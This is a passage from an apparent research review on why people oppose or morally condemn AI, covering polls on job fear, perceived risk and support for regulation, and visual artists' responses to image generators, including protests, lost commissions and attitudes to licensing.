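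The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about particular uses, including AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed each use. Most opponents said they would not change their minds even if the benefits were great and the risks small. They also tended to say that a small amount of the use was as wrong as a large amount, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everybody approved. An earlier version, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports such a majority among opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools, but not among opponents of chatbots.

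In the sample, 44% opposed the least popular use of AI. Even if none of them could have been persuaded otherwise, they would have been a slightly smaller share than the 45% who wanted genetically modified food banned no matter what. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author, describes the people who moralise AI as a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

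Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a statistical model in which one underlying attitude produces all the answers fitted better than models with separate attitudes to each use of AI. People who condemned AI art therefore tended to condemn legal tools and companions as well. This is the finding most relevant to the effort grievance, which predicts a different pattern. Artists and lawyers train for years but nobody trains to be a romantic companion, so people who object on behalf of trained workers should condemn AI art and legal tools and care much less about AI companions.

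The single factor doesn't conflict with the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that people judge uses of AI by several distinct qualities. Suppose one person rates their disapproval of AI art at 5 and of AI companions at 7, while another rates them at 2 and 4. Both disapprove of companions two points more than art, and the qualities of the two uses can explain that gap. The first person also disapproves of each use three points more than the second does, and a general attitude can explain that. The single factor is therefore evidence that some people are more hostile to AI in general, but it doesn't show why. General distrust of technology companies or a habit of agreeing with strongly worded statements would produce the same pattern.

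In the last study, the researchers gave earlier participants a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them, 75 days after the survey for one group and 573 days after for the other. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This is good evidence that their survey answers were sincere, since they gave up a benefit long afterwards, but ordinary dislike of AI could also last that long.

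### Reasons or excuses

One reading of these results is that people react against AI first and then look for reasons. The researchers lean towards this view. They found that people who moralised AI usually defended their position in practical terms but also said that no practical benefit would change it. The summary reprinted by Marginal Revolution suggests that a person who offers three reasons in turn, each "dissolving under mild scrutiny", is probably feeling rather than thinking. The underlying theory comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. As *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* explains, he holds that quick intuitions produce most moral judgements and that reasoning defends them afterwards, like a lawyer for a client. If this is right, the water that data centres use and the years that illustrators spend learning to draw might be interchangeable arguments, and answering either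 would not reduce opposition.

The evidence that people's attitudes came before their reasons is indirect. The surveys recorded both together, and the grading task showed only that the attitudes came before the behaviour.

On the second reading, people react morally because they really believe something is harmful or unfair. The dispute over genetically modified food gives this reading a good deal of support. *No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) reanalysed the data of Scott and colleagues. Among opponents who claimed that no benefit would change their minds, perceived risk was still the best predictor of support for regulation (a coefficient of 0.56, against 0.41 among other opponents), while disgust had no significant effect. Gray and Schein argue that these people could not imagine safe modified food, so they answered as if it were harmful. They point out that nearly anyone would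 agree child prostitution should be illegal however great the benefits, but that people object to it entirely because it harms children.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies that tested the question used to identify absolutists. Most of the supposed absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. Absolutism almost disappeared once the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it. Most opponents would welcome modified food in a world where they could imagine it being safe and useful.

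The same doubt applies to AI. The statement that a job should stay off-limits "no matter how advanced AI becomes" has much the same form, so some of Friis and Riley's 12% may come from people who cannot picture an AI being good at the job. Their evidence is a bit stronger than the evidence on food, because they also asked people to imagine an AI that did the work better, and support for automating most other jobs rose. But people may be unable to imagine a machine outperforming a priest if part of a priest's job is to be a person.

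Another problem is that benefits and risks are not the consequences that people with the effort grievance care about. An illustrator might agree that image generators should be banned however great the benefits, since the benefits go to other people. The researchers would then count her as insensitive to consequences, yet she might withdraw her objection if trained illustrators could again earn more than beginners. A reader of Inzlicht's blog, Speak Now Regret Later, suggested that people may also resort to moral language because nobody answered their milder objections, which would make a real complaint look like a fixed conviction.

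An experiment could test whether unfairness contributes to people's opposition or is only an excuse for it. Researchers would describe the same image generator to everyone, but tell some people that it had reduced trained illustrators' pay to that of beginners, and tell others that pay still rose with training. If people who object that AI wastes years of training were less opposed in the second group, that objection was part of their reason. If they were just as opposed and cited water use instead, it was probably an excuse. A similar experiment could test the complaint about consent by varying whether artists gave permission and were paid for the use of their work as training data.

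Repeated surveys would help show whether the belief that AI wastes years of training comes before opposition to AI. Researchers would have to ask the same people at least twice about both their attitudes and their reasons, then see whether the belief predicts later opposition among people who were equally opposed at the start. They would also need enough people in trades that AI threatens. If the complaint is a real fairness claim, it should be stronger among people with ten years in a threatened trade than among newcomers to that trade or people with ten years in a trade that AI doesn't threaten. If it is a moral reaction to AI in general, there is no reason to expect either difference.

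## What predicts support for restricting AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, including many who do not expect to lose their own jobs to it. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, and nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) found a similar jump in Switzerland in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed about 1,500 adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" for making various decisions rose from 23% to 30%.

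In Pew's June survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. In a Gallup poll, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). This worry rose among workers with and without a college degree, according to a Malaysian news report on the poll, Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026).

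In Pew's figures, the age groups that most expect AI to cause job losses are not the most concerned about AI, as they should be if the prospect of job losses were the main source of concern.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
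| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

People over 65 are the least likely to expect fewer jobs and the most likely to be concerned. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly in two years, while the share who were concerned fell nine points. The youngest adults were the only group in which both shares changed substantially in the same direction.

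Unfairness to people who worked for their skills doesn't explain these figures well either. People in their fifties have had decades to build skills, and most still earn a living from them, yet they are now the least concerned age group. Adults under 30 have the fewest years of training behind them. But someone halfway through a degree may be angrier than anyone to see it lose value, so age is a poor guide to how much a person has at stake.

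Many people have a different complaint about fairness, which is that owners will get most of the gains from AI. Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, commissioned Ipsos to survey 1,533 people in the workforce in June 2026. In the group's report, *AI at Work* (2026), 51% thought that widespread use of AI at work would benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, 6% thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought it would benefit nobody. People who think owners will gain most may well feel cheated, but their complaint applies to a warehouse worker with a week's training as much as to a translator with ten years'.

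Many people also want AI to develop more slowly or under tighter rules. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities in both parties said the government had not done enough to regulate AI (The Brighter Side of News, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*). Yet 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten did not trust American companies to develop it responsibly.

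### Perceived risk and trust

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey asked 1,099 American adults in mid-2023 about their beliefs about AI and their support for restricting it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the answers to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. They measured perceived risk by averaging four answers about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, people in the USA, or future generations.

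The first model predicts support for restricting AI from trust in government, companies and AI, and the second adds perceived risk. In the table, 0.20 means that support is 0.20 standard deviations higher when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other predictors stay the same.

| Predictor | Slowdown, before adding risk | Slowdown, after adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, after adding risk |
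|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

A person who scored 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale tended to score about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and about one point higher on support for bans. Age, gender, race, income, education, politics and experience with AI together accounted for only 6% to 8% of the differences in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

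The near-zero correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown (−0.05) is misleading, because people who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies, and people who trusted the companies saw less need for rules. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with equal trust in the companies and the technology, those with more trust in the government supported restrictions more strongly.

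Perceived risk is a problematic explanation for support for bans, because someone who tells a pollster that AI will probably cause human extinction has come close to saying that it should be banned. The researchers also asked all their questions at the same time, so a general hostility to AI could have produced both answers. In the studies by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, a single attitude similarly seemed to lie behind people's moral objections to different uses of AI.

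Perceived risk was an equally prominent predictor in a newer and much larger survey. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People agreed more strongly that AI "requires regulation" if they saw it as a high risk, knew more about it, or were older, richer or better educated. Gender, occupation, political ideology and trust in technology firms or government made no significant difference.

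Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of made-up regulatory proposals. Each proposal was randomly assigned to put safety or innovation first, to put government or firms in charge, and to be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. It was about as strong for AI at work as for AI in policing and war. But for AI at work, people had no clear preference between government and firms as the regulator.

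The two surveys disagree about trust, possibly because agreeing that AI needs some regulation is a much weaker position than supporting a ban. The role of politics is also uncertain. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyses a 2023 German survey, links support for legal limits strongly to political alignment and to whether people think existing policy is adequate. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that concern about AI varied with experience of tools like ChatGPT, trust in science, gender, and how strongly people felt that new technology should wait until it is known to be safe.

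Perceived risk is the most consistent predictor in this research, but also the vaguest. A respondent who agrees that AI may be "harmful to people in the USA" could be thinking of killer robots, unemployment, or unfairness to a relative who spent eight years becoming an illustrator. The regressions therefore can't rule out unfairness to people who worked for their skills as a cause of opposition, because the answers about risk may include some of that concern.

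### Are skilled or exposed people more opposed?

The national surveys give at best mixed evidence that people with long training are more hostile to AI. Support for regulation rose with education in the seven-country survey, but Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else. In the 2023 American survey, education made no difference to support for slowdowns or bans.

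A European Commission survey found that fear about jobs was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). In the Ipsos survey, 46% of American workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those with only a high school education. Workers earning under $50,000 were about twice as likely as high earners to think AI would replace them altogether (10% against 5%). Yet two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work in general worse, and this varied little by education or income. Skilled workers seem to be roughly as pessimistic as others about work in general, but more hopeful about their own jobs.

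These averages are weak evidence about the people who complain most loudly. A national sample of 2,000 will contain very few illustrators or translators, and broad occupational categories group them with accountants and managers, many of whom AI has helped. So there could still be a strong grievance in a few small trades even though Lundgren and Tallberg find no difference between occupations.

A job's exposure to AI is also hard to separate from the training it requires. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. Psychologists, lawyers and mathematicians are near the top, and roofers and house builders are near the bottom. If a survey found lawyers more opposed to AI than roofers, the cause could be either their years of study or the threat to their jobs. Comparing mathematicians with transport clerks would be a better test,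 because their exposure scores are almost the same (1.37 and 1.41) but mathematicians train for much longer.

Inglese's own study comes closest to testing the grievance. He argues that graduates are used to thinking that success depends on effort, so when AI reduces their job prospects they may feel that society has broken a promise. He combined data on job vacancies and occupations' exposure to AI to estimate how badly AI had hurt graduates' prospects in each of 18 fields of study. He then used a British survey that followed the same people between 2017 and 2024 to see whether their attitudes changed as their fields became more exposed.

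The effects on fairness beliefs were very small. Agreement with the fairness statement rose by 0.006 to 0.011 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in a field's exposure, depending on which of three exposure measures was used, and only the largest effect was statistically significant. A second analysis compared more and less exposed fields before and after ChatGPT's release and found no significant effect on any of the measures. Support for redistribution rose a little more consistently, but there was little sign of a change in voting.

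Those results are weak evidence against the idea that people oppose AI because it is unfair to those who worked for their skills. The survey statement was that "ordinary people do not get their fair share" of the nation's wealth. A graphic designer who thinks AI has wasted her degree might have no view on that, and a retired docker might strongly agree with it. The data also end in 2024, before AI could do many of the longer tasks it does now, and the survey had no question about restricting AI.

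What people want from their work seems to matter more than how long they trained for it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. It sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs: pay (26%), purpose or learning (about a third), the people they worked with (23%) and recognition or prestige (17%). Overall, workers who valued pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects. But among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" increased most steeply for those who valued something other than pay.

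Workers who value prestige should be the most likely to feel that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills, since a hard-won skill is a common way to earn standing. Jacobs asked workers what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to give up their jobs. Those who valued prestige typically asked for 60%, less than those who valued pay (70%) or purpose (80%), and most of them said they would move on to other work, such as starting a business. Some of them may therefore respond to AI by seeking standing elsewhere, which in Adams's terms is leaving the exchange. Jacobs also found the four groups spread fairly evenly across incomes and across white-collar and blue-collar jobs, so highly trained workers are not the only ones attached to work for its own sake. These findings are correlations, and Jacobs did not measure support for restricting AI.

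### Telling people that machines threaten their jobs

Some researchers have tested whether job fear changes people's opinions by telling a randomly chosen group that machines threaten their work and comparing their opinions with everyone else's. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments before generative AI was a consumer product. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) quotes her as saying that telling people about automation did not "increase support for policies that will prepare workers for future technological disruptions." It did not change their opposition to globalisation either.

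Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) reprints a column by economists who found that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and that workers planned to join a union rather than retrain or change occupation. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that giving people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs made them less worried on average. The information changed the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand.

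That last result suggests one way to reconcile the others. If information makes half of a sample five points more favourable to a policy and the other half five points less favourable, the average doesn't move and the information appears to have had no effect. Zhang's null result could hide such a split. It could also be correct for the policies she asked about, since workers who fear losing their jobs may want a union or higher taxes on the rich but not a training course.

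*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a mid-2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom that let people try generative AI instead of reading about it. Using it improved their opinion of the technology and did not make them feel that their own jobs were at greater risk, yet it increased their support for progressive social policy. The researchers had expected people to want more protection if they felt at risk themselves, so concern for others may partly explain the increase. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* reports the researchers' warning that the study took place before companies had built such tools into much of their work, and that people may since have come to feel the risk more personally.

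Two later studies address this more directly. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* compares the effect of expert forecasts with that of personal encounters with AI, using 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, an April 2026 conference paper, corrects people's beliefs about how likely their jobs are to be automated, and measures their economic anxiety and the policies they support. If fear of losing work causes opposition to AI, people who learn that their risk is higher than they thought should become more willing to restrict AI.

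Most of this work, though, is about compensating workers after they lose out. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) separates compensation from "protectionist" policies, which stop or slow the technology itself. People who were worried about technology favoured slowing it down but had little extra demand for compensation. Most workers at that time thought new technology had positive effects on the workplace and saw no need to slow it. Bullock and colleagues also cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulating it, but only among people who knew more about technology.

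Experiments provide reasonable evidence that a threat to jobs can lead at least some people to support restrictions. None of them separates that effect from a sense of unfairness to people who worked for their skills, because a message that AI will replace lawyers threatens both their income and the value of their years of study. To separate the two, researchers would need to hold the job threat constant and vary the amount of training the job requires.

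Politicians have mostly not responded to complaints about AI's effects on work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and fewer than 1% were about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55% were to invest in AI and encourage its use, 22% were to regulate or restrict it, 21% were about training and 2% were about compensation. The proposals to regulate most often concerned copyright and protection for the creative industries and media (36%), ahead of safeguards against job loss (27%).

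Parliaments have been more receptive to the complaint that AI uses people's work without consent than to the complaint that it is unfair to people who worked for their skills, perhaps only because they already have copyright law to amend.

### Sabotage at work

Some workers resist AI without calling for a law against it. In an April 2026 survey commissioned by a technology vendor, 29% of knowledge workers admitted to sabotaging AI at work, and 30% of those cited fear for their jobs as a reason. So about 9% of those surveyed sabotaged AI and cited job fear, while another 20% sabotaged it without giving that reason.

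This 20% may not have been aggrieved about their training, since people also resist software because it is bad, because it makes more work for them, or because their manager chose it without asking. The figure also depends heavily on the definition of sabotage, which could include anything from corrupting data to quietly ignoring a tool. A company that sells technology to employers has a reason to publicise a problem that employers might pay to solve. A worker who undermines a chatbot in her own office may be happy for other offices to use it, so sabotage is weak evidence of support for restrictions.

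### The question that is missing

The polls and regressions above measure concern, job fear, trust, perceived risk and beliefs about who will gain. They do not measure whether people think AI is unfair to those who trained for years because it makes their skills worth less. Inglese's statement about shares of wealth comes closest, but it is only loosely related. This gap matters more than any single result, because reanalyzing the data cannot reveal an attitude that nobody asked about.

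A usable question would have to offer a respectable answer on both sides, because people tend to agree with a statement that sounds sympathetic. For example:

"AI can now do some work that people train for years to do, and this can make their skills worth less. Some say this is unfair to the people who trained. Others say that skills have always lost value when technology changes. Which is closer to your view?"

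A follow-up survey should ask how angry this makes the respondent, if at all, because relative deprivation predicts behaviour better when researchers measure anger. It would need separate questions on losing one's own income, on the use of people's work without permission, and on whether the law should limit AI in a given line of work even if that raised prices. It should also ask how long the respondent trained and whether AI can already do the work.

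Asking about everything at once is necessary because these complaints overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for restrictions has a correlation of 0.3 with the effort grievance and 0.4 with job fear, and that the two complaints have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The effect of the effort grievance with job fear held constant, in standard deviations, is

(0.3 − 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = 0.06 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.09.

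The same calculation for job fear gives 0.22 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.34. Researchers who asked only about wasted training would find a correlation of 0.3 and might report wasted training as a major cause of opposition, even though most of the correlation came from fear of losing work. Likewise, researchers who asked only about job fear would attribute some of the effect of the grievance over wasted training to job fear.

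The wording also allows an experiment in which half of the respondents read that people train "for years" to do the work and half read that they train "for a few weeks", with the same number of jobs at risk in both versions. If people oppose AI partly because they think it is unfair to those who worked for their skills, support for restricting AI should be higher in the first half. With 1,500 people in each half, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The Friis and Riley ratings, in which biostatisticians scored about the same as switchboard operators, suggest that the gap among the general public would be small. It could be much larger among people who have trained for years to do work that AI can now do.

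## Visual artists and image generators

National polls include so few illustrators that evidence of their views comes from surveys of their trade and from their protests. The first big protest took place on ArtStation, a portfolio site owned by Epic Games where artists look for work in games and film. In early December 2022 users noticed AI-generated pictures on its main page. The following week they began filling their portfolios with copies of an image by the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov, which showed a red "no" sign over the letters "AI". The illustrator Nicholas Kole, who set off the protest, says in VICE's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) that he wanted a policy that served the site's "skilled craftspeople."

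Moderators removed the signs and users posted more of them, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. By 16 December, ArtStation had added a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to keep a picture out of AI systems. This did not satisfy the protesters, because untagged pictures stayed available and artists had to tag their work one piece at a time. The site also continued to allow AI pictures.

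The protesters complained about effort and consent together. Nanitchkov tweeted that artists and photographers put "time, love and dedication" into work that selfish people then stole, as Edwards reports in *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation*. Andrew Menjivar, a concept artist at the games company Blizzard, says in 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* that artists should not have to compete with "automated slop built off the backs of their hard work." In both statements, the effort mainly makes the theft worse. The sculptor George Crudo objected on more commercial grounds, saying that people came to ArtStation to hire humans and that AI pictures were taking attention away from them.

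The artists' demands separate these complaints a little better. A tag that worked perfectly would have answered the complaint about consent, but not Kole's demand to keep AI pictures off a site for professional portfolios. Someone could make that demand even if AI companies had licensed every picture in their training sets. But Kole also argued that the pictures did not belong there because their makers had mined "the labor of real humans", so licensing might have removed some of his objection.

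Artists have mostly asked courts and lawmakers to make developers get their consent. In January 2023 Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued three companies, including Stability AI and Midjourney, for copyright infringement. In October 2025 the Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creators, about 71% of whom drew for a living. According to Amber V's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"*, 92.8% wanted the law to make developers list the copyrighted works they train on. Most (61.6%) wanted developers to need permission in advance, and another 26.6% wanted training banned in principle. In January 2026 five British creators' organisations lobbied Parliament, calling generative AI "the greatest act of theft in modern history", as PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports. Copyright law gives artists some hope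 of winning these demands, so the demands are a poor guide to what artists resent most.

### What happened to commissions

Image generators seem to have reduced both the amount of freelance work and the pay for it. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied the freelance marketplace Upwork before and after DALL-E and Midjourney came out in 2022. Designers, image editors and artists got 3.7% fewer jobs a month and earned 9.4% less, according to CoBS Insights' *AI tools cause a decline in freelancer work and income* (2023), which implies about 6% less per job. In INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, Hui adds that high-quality freelancers "are losing out more than anyone else." Being unusually good at the work therefore gave no protection, which fits the complaint that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills.

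Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, examined Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI Image Generator, which makes pictures in that style. It could not easily keep a character consistent between panels, so it threatened illustrators much more than comic artists. The next month AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics. Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to a commercial page cut theirs by 14.3%. Each illustration also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matter because artists turn viewers into paying subscribers. The study did not measure income, but uploads fell most among illustrators of characters that AI users also favoured, which suggests that competition, and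 not just discouragement, contributed to the decline.

Across the United States, however, Christos Makridis found little sign that artists' employment or wages fell between 2017 and 2024, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). His category includes performers as well as people who draw, so the average could easily hide losses among illustrators. The data also end before the latest image generators were released.

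Prices can fall even for artists who use AI themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of whom used generative AI. Most of these users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Clients have the same tools and know how quickly the work can now be done, so they base the price on the shorter time and not on the freelancer's earlier training.

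Artists' own reports of losses vary widely. In the Japanese survey, about 12% had lost income to AI in the past year, and 2.7% had lost more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. A smaller survey of about 300 Japanese creators in spring 2026 found that 22% had lost income, mainly because of fewer corporate orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. In a survey of British photographers, 58% said they had lost work, but only about 600 of the Association of Photographers' estimated 3,000 members replied. If none of the others had lost work, the share among all members would be about 12%.

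Some buyers still pay for effort. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people from a Chinese community in which fans commission drawings of anime characters. A buyer who suspects an artist of using AI can challenge her to draw something new on a livestream. Both sides often leave money with an intermediary, sometimes two or three times the price of the commission, and community members vote on whether she made the disputed picture unaided. These buyers knew about image generators but kept hiring people because they valued the labour and care. Their main worry was that artists would misrepresent the time and effort behind a picture, and their second was that artists would feed the buyers' character designs into AI models without permission. The main worry is about getting less effort than they paid for, which is not quite the artist's complaint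 that her effort has lost its value.

### A survey of 378 professionals

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 people between October 2025 and January 2026, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. They found 35 of them through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from social media and had to prove they were professionals, for example by sharing a portfolio. Three-quarters made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

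Almost all of them (99%) disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. In their work, 85% never used any generative AI and 88% never used image generators. The survey measured dislike and refusal to use the tools but not support for legal restrictions, so it doesn't show whether grievance led to political opposition.

Artists refused AI in several ways. Some had tried the early generators and given them up. One had stopped updating Photoshop and kept switching off new AI features, and another had dropped Adobe's software, fearing the company would train models on clients' work. Others chose clients who did not want AI. Refusing is harder when someone else brings AI into the job. One 3D artist had received AI-generated images from clients as a starting point.

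Roughly a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said they did neither. Pressure to use it came mostly from formal employers. One artist's former boss said that employees "who want a future in this company need to embrace" AI. Freelancers were more likely to have clients who discouraged it because of worries about copyright, quality or reputation, so some have a business reason to refuse AI as well as a principled one. A scientific illustrator said that art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it.

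Respondents reported more harm to their prospects than to their current income:

| Effect of generative AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Believe they compete with AI | 80% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Less individual bargaining power | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter deadlines | 33% |

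In the comments that Jiang and her co-authors quote, lack of consent is the clearest moral reason for refusing to use AI. One illustrator stopped using Midjourney on learning that its developers had used art without permission. The harms that artists reported were mainly to income and job security, and one art director had been fired. Hardly anyone complained separately that AI had made years of training worth less, but the questionnaire focused on work and careers, so artists had little opportunity to say so. The researchers also did not ask artists to rank their reasons for disliking AI.

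Artists may also see no reason to separate the two complaints. Petre and Ticona interviewed creative workers and found them largely uninterested in whether AI could match human work. The workers felt that if it could, "that's only because it stole from them." On this view, the machine's skill is the artists' own, and taking their pictures allowed it to destroy the value of their training.

### Who profits

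An earlier survey gives the best evidence that artists' objections are not only about their own pay. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 459 artists. The researchers recruited some through social media, flyers and artists' groups, and others through a commercial survey panel. About 62% agreed that AI models were a threat to art workers, 45% agreed that they were a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both.

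The survey also asked artists what compensation they would consider fair if developers trained a model on their work. About 51% chose an answer saying they needed no payment. The most common answer, chosen by 22.8%, was that they did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit from their art. About 37% wanted a fee or a share of the profits.

Artists who turn down the fee but still object to the company's profits gain nothing by objecting. Their objection makes more sense as a complaint about fairness, since the company is being rewarded for work that other people did. An artist who cared only about income would take the fee, and would mind the company's profits only if they reduced her own. In Adams's terms, artists who refuse the fee want to restore equity by reducing the company's outcomes instead of raising their own.

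Lovato and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the whole 51% cared about who profited. About 29% of respondents attached a condition about profit, including the 5.8% who did not want anyone else to profit. The rest of the 51%, about 22% of respondents, would have donated their work or did not need to profit. The number of people making the fairness complaint was therefore somewhat smaller than the number who wanted to be paid.

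The answers are also consistent with fear of losing work. The question was about payment for training data, and an artist might turn down a small fee while worrying a good deal about losing commissions. Some respondents worked in arts-related fields and may not have depended on selling art, which would make it easier to turn down money. The objection to profit is closer to the consent grievance than to the effort grievance, because an artist could raise the same objection about a sketch that took her five minutes.

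More recent surveys suggest that many artists would refuse a licence. Among the British photographers, 98.4% wanted compensation for past infringements, but 89.9% were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning. In the Japanese survey, a third of respondents rejected every revenue-sharing model. If artists objected only to the missing payment, these offers should have been more popular. Since the photographers were willing to take money for past infringements, they may have been refusing to help build a competitor. They may also have wanted a right to say no, or expected tiny fees, since the reported question did not mention a price.

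### Artists who came to accept AI

A small group of painters in China became much more positive about AI over five years. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 11 professional digital painters and six hobbyists through social media in 2021 for *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*. Each year the painters answered a questionnaire with a 0 to 10 scale and gave an interview.

| Year | Painters taking part | Positive attitude to using AI in creative work | Importance of clarifying copyright and authorship |
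|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 2.18 | 7.82 |
| 2022 | 15 | 1.20 | 8.40 |
| 2023 | 14 | 5.07 | 9.07 |
| 2024 | 13 | 8.07 | 9.57 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7.57 | 9.57 |

Four painters dropping out can't explain the change. Even if all four had given a zero in 2025, the average would have been about 5.8, well above its starting point. Better software and pressure from colleagues and clients seem to explain much of the change. One professional said in 2024 that he had "no choice", because AI could finish in a minute what took him ten days.

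Concern about copyright rose while opposition to AI fell sharply, so people can want clearer copyright rules without rejecting the technology. The item was about the copyright of AI-generated works, though, and some painters may have been thinking about owning their own AI-assisted pictures. Painters who accepted AI were not necessarily happy with its effects. In 2025, one who had gone from one concept drawing a week to three a day said that her salary had barely changed.

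The study also quotes a painter who stated the effort grievance unusually clearly. In 2022 she said that hearing people call AI collages creative felt "like an insult to years of training." She had been drawing for seven years and was a hobbyist, so she had no painting income to lose. Her complaint was about recognition more than price, and the group as a whole still changed its mind.

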